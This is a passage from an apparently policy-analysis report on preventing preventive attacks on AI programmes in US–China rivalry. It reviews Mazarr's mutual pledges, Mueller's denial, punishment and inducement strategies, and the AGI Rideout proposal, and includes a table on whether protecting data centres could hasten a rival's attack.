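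Some assurances could make matters worse. For example, new rules for secret programmes that develop AI-derived weapons might lead a rival to conclude that the United States was about to have such weapons. The rival would then think it had less time for preventive military action.

### Mazarr's mutual pledges

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Because both states would make the promise, it would cover the leader's window for preventive attack as well as the rival's.

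Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little to rely on promises alone. His strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, adds better intelligence about the other side's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Besides protecting AI programmes, the country would prepare its infrastructure and population for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Mazarr wants this resilience to discourage attacks, as secure second-strike forces did in the Cold War.

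The strategy works only if both states can follow it. If the American lead kept growing, China could not avoid falling decisively behind, and a pledge signed when the two were close in capability might not survive. Mazarr thinks a decisive lead is unlikely because he expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly. The pledges would be easy to keep if he is right. Otherwise, their success would depend on whether China could make itself resilient enough without equally good AI.

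### Mueller's three strategies

Karl Mueller's chapter in the collection sorts the ways of averting a preventive attack into denial, punishment and inducement.

Denial makes an attack less likely to succeed, through defences, concealment, hardened buildings or spare capacity. The defender pays most of the cost in advance and has to cover every important weakness, since the attacker can choose any that remain. Mueller adds that a low chance of success deters only if attacking is expensive. If success were worth 100 times the cost of an attempt, any chance above 1% would make it worthwhile. Some cyberattacks may be that cheap. Mueller also counts strikes on an adversary's offensive capabilities as denial, but these would themselves be preventive attacks and could start a major war.

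Threatening retaliation may cost less, because the United States and China already have the forces for it. Both could probably deter a large missile attack this way. A small act of sabotage is harder to deter, since the victim may not know who did it and may not want to start a war over it. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme in return might not work either, because a state that was losing the race could accept that damage if the leader lost more.

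Inducement makes peace more attractive. The leader could share technology, be more open about its plans or even deliberately leave its data centres vulnerable. Mueller thinks such offers work best when the benefits last only as long as the other side behaves well. He doubts that they would achieve much between the United States and China in the near term, but warns against assuming that the two will always be as hostile as they are now.

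These strategies can conflict. A leader cannot protect its data centres as well as possible and also reassure its rival by leaving them exposed. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without undermining another, such as better ways to identify an attacker. He also advises the US government not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The government may have trouble following this advice because AI companies have good reasons to make large claims to investors.

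China might also not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States do the expensive research and then copy the results, a plan that sabotage would undermine. This complicates Brundage's proposal to protect advanced models from theft. Good security would keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but it would also remove one of China's reasons to let the American programme succeed.

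### AGI Rideout

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) builds on the idea of denial. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to be able to avoid disaster however the race goes, not to win the race or slow it.

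The two parts affect different windows. A more resilient American AI industry is harder for China to stop by force. Countermeasures give the United States less reason to attack China's programme, because a Chinese breakthrough would harm the United States less. In the formula from Patell and Guest's appendix, countermeasures reduce V. If they made domination five times as bad as war instead of ten times, the tolerable chance of aggression would rise from 10% to 20%.

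China could do the same, and if the United States wanted stability, it would have reason to allow this. But if the US government hoped to turn its lead into dominance, it would see Chinese countermeasures as a threat to its plans and might think its own window to act was closing.

Rideout does not depend on a particular forecast. In RAND's interview about the strategy, Mueller says that most of the argument applies to advanced AI in general, whether or not it takes the form of a single AGI. But the strategy works only if countermeasures arrive in time. If AI made a new weapon possible within months and the defence took years to develop, the United States could prepare as Frelinger and Mueller advise and still be exposed for a while.

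### Whether protection could hurry an attack

One objection to protection is that visible work on it gives the rival an earlier deadline for attacking, as Russia's railway building did for Germany in 1914. The danger's peak can be estimated from the timeline at the start of this report, where the rival needs four months to prepare an attack and the lead becomes decisive in month 24.

| Protection complete | Rival recognises the threat | Earliest attack | Usable months |
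|---|---|---|---|
| Not before month 24 | Month 15 | Month 19 | 5 |
| Month 21 | Month 15 | Month 19 | 2 |
| Month 21, and the work alarms the rival | Month 12 | Month 16 | 5 |
| Month 18 | Month 15 | Month 19 | None |
| Month 18, and the work alarms the rival | Month 12 | Month 16 | 2 |

If the work does not alarm the rival, protection shortens the window or removes it. Even then, finishing in month 21 would mean the rival had to start preparing by month 17 instead of month 20, leaving it only two months to negotiate first instead of five. If the work does alarm the rival, finishing in month 21 does not help, because the window is still five months long and opens three months sooner.

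The objection is therefore strongest against protection that is slow, conspicuous and late. Moving data centres underground would take years and be easy to see. Storing copies of AI models in several places is quick and looks like ordinary business practice, though it would not replace destroyed chips. A leader that spread out its data centres from the beginning might finish before anyone regarded its programme as a threat. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult to attack effectively, which suggests that the United States has partly spread out its AI industry without planning to.

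Leaving the programme exposed instead would be unsafe because it could tempt a rival to attack in a crisis. Exposure would reassure the rival only if the rival believed it could do enough damage to punish the leader for breaking its promises. The US government would also find deliberate vulnerability hard to arrange because so many data centres are controlled by different companies.

A rival has less need to threaten the leader's data centres if it can punish the leader in some other way, most obviously by nuclear retaliation. If the leader protected its AI programme but avoided work that endangered the rival's nuclear forces, the rival could no longer stop the programme but could still defend its survival. If the leader was also learning to track the rival's submarines and intercept its missiles, the rival would have much more reason to attack before the programme was fully protected.
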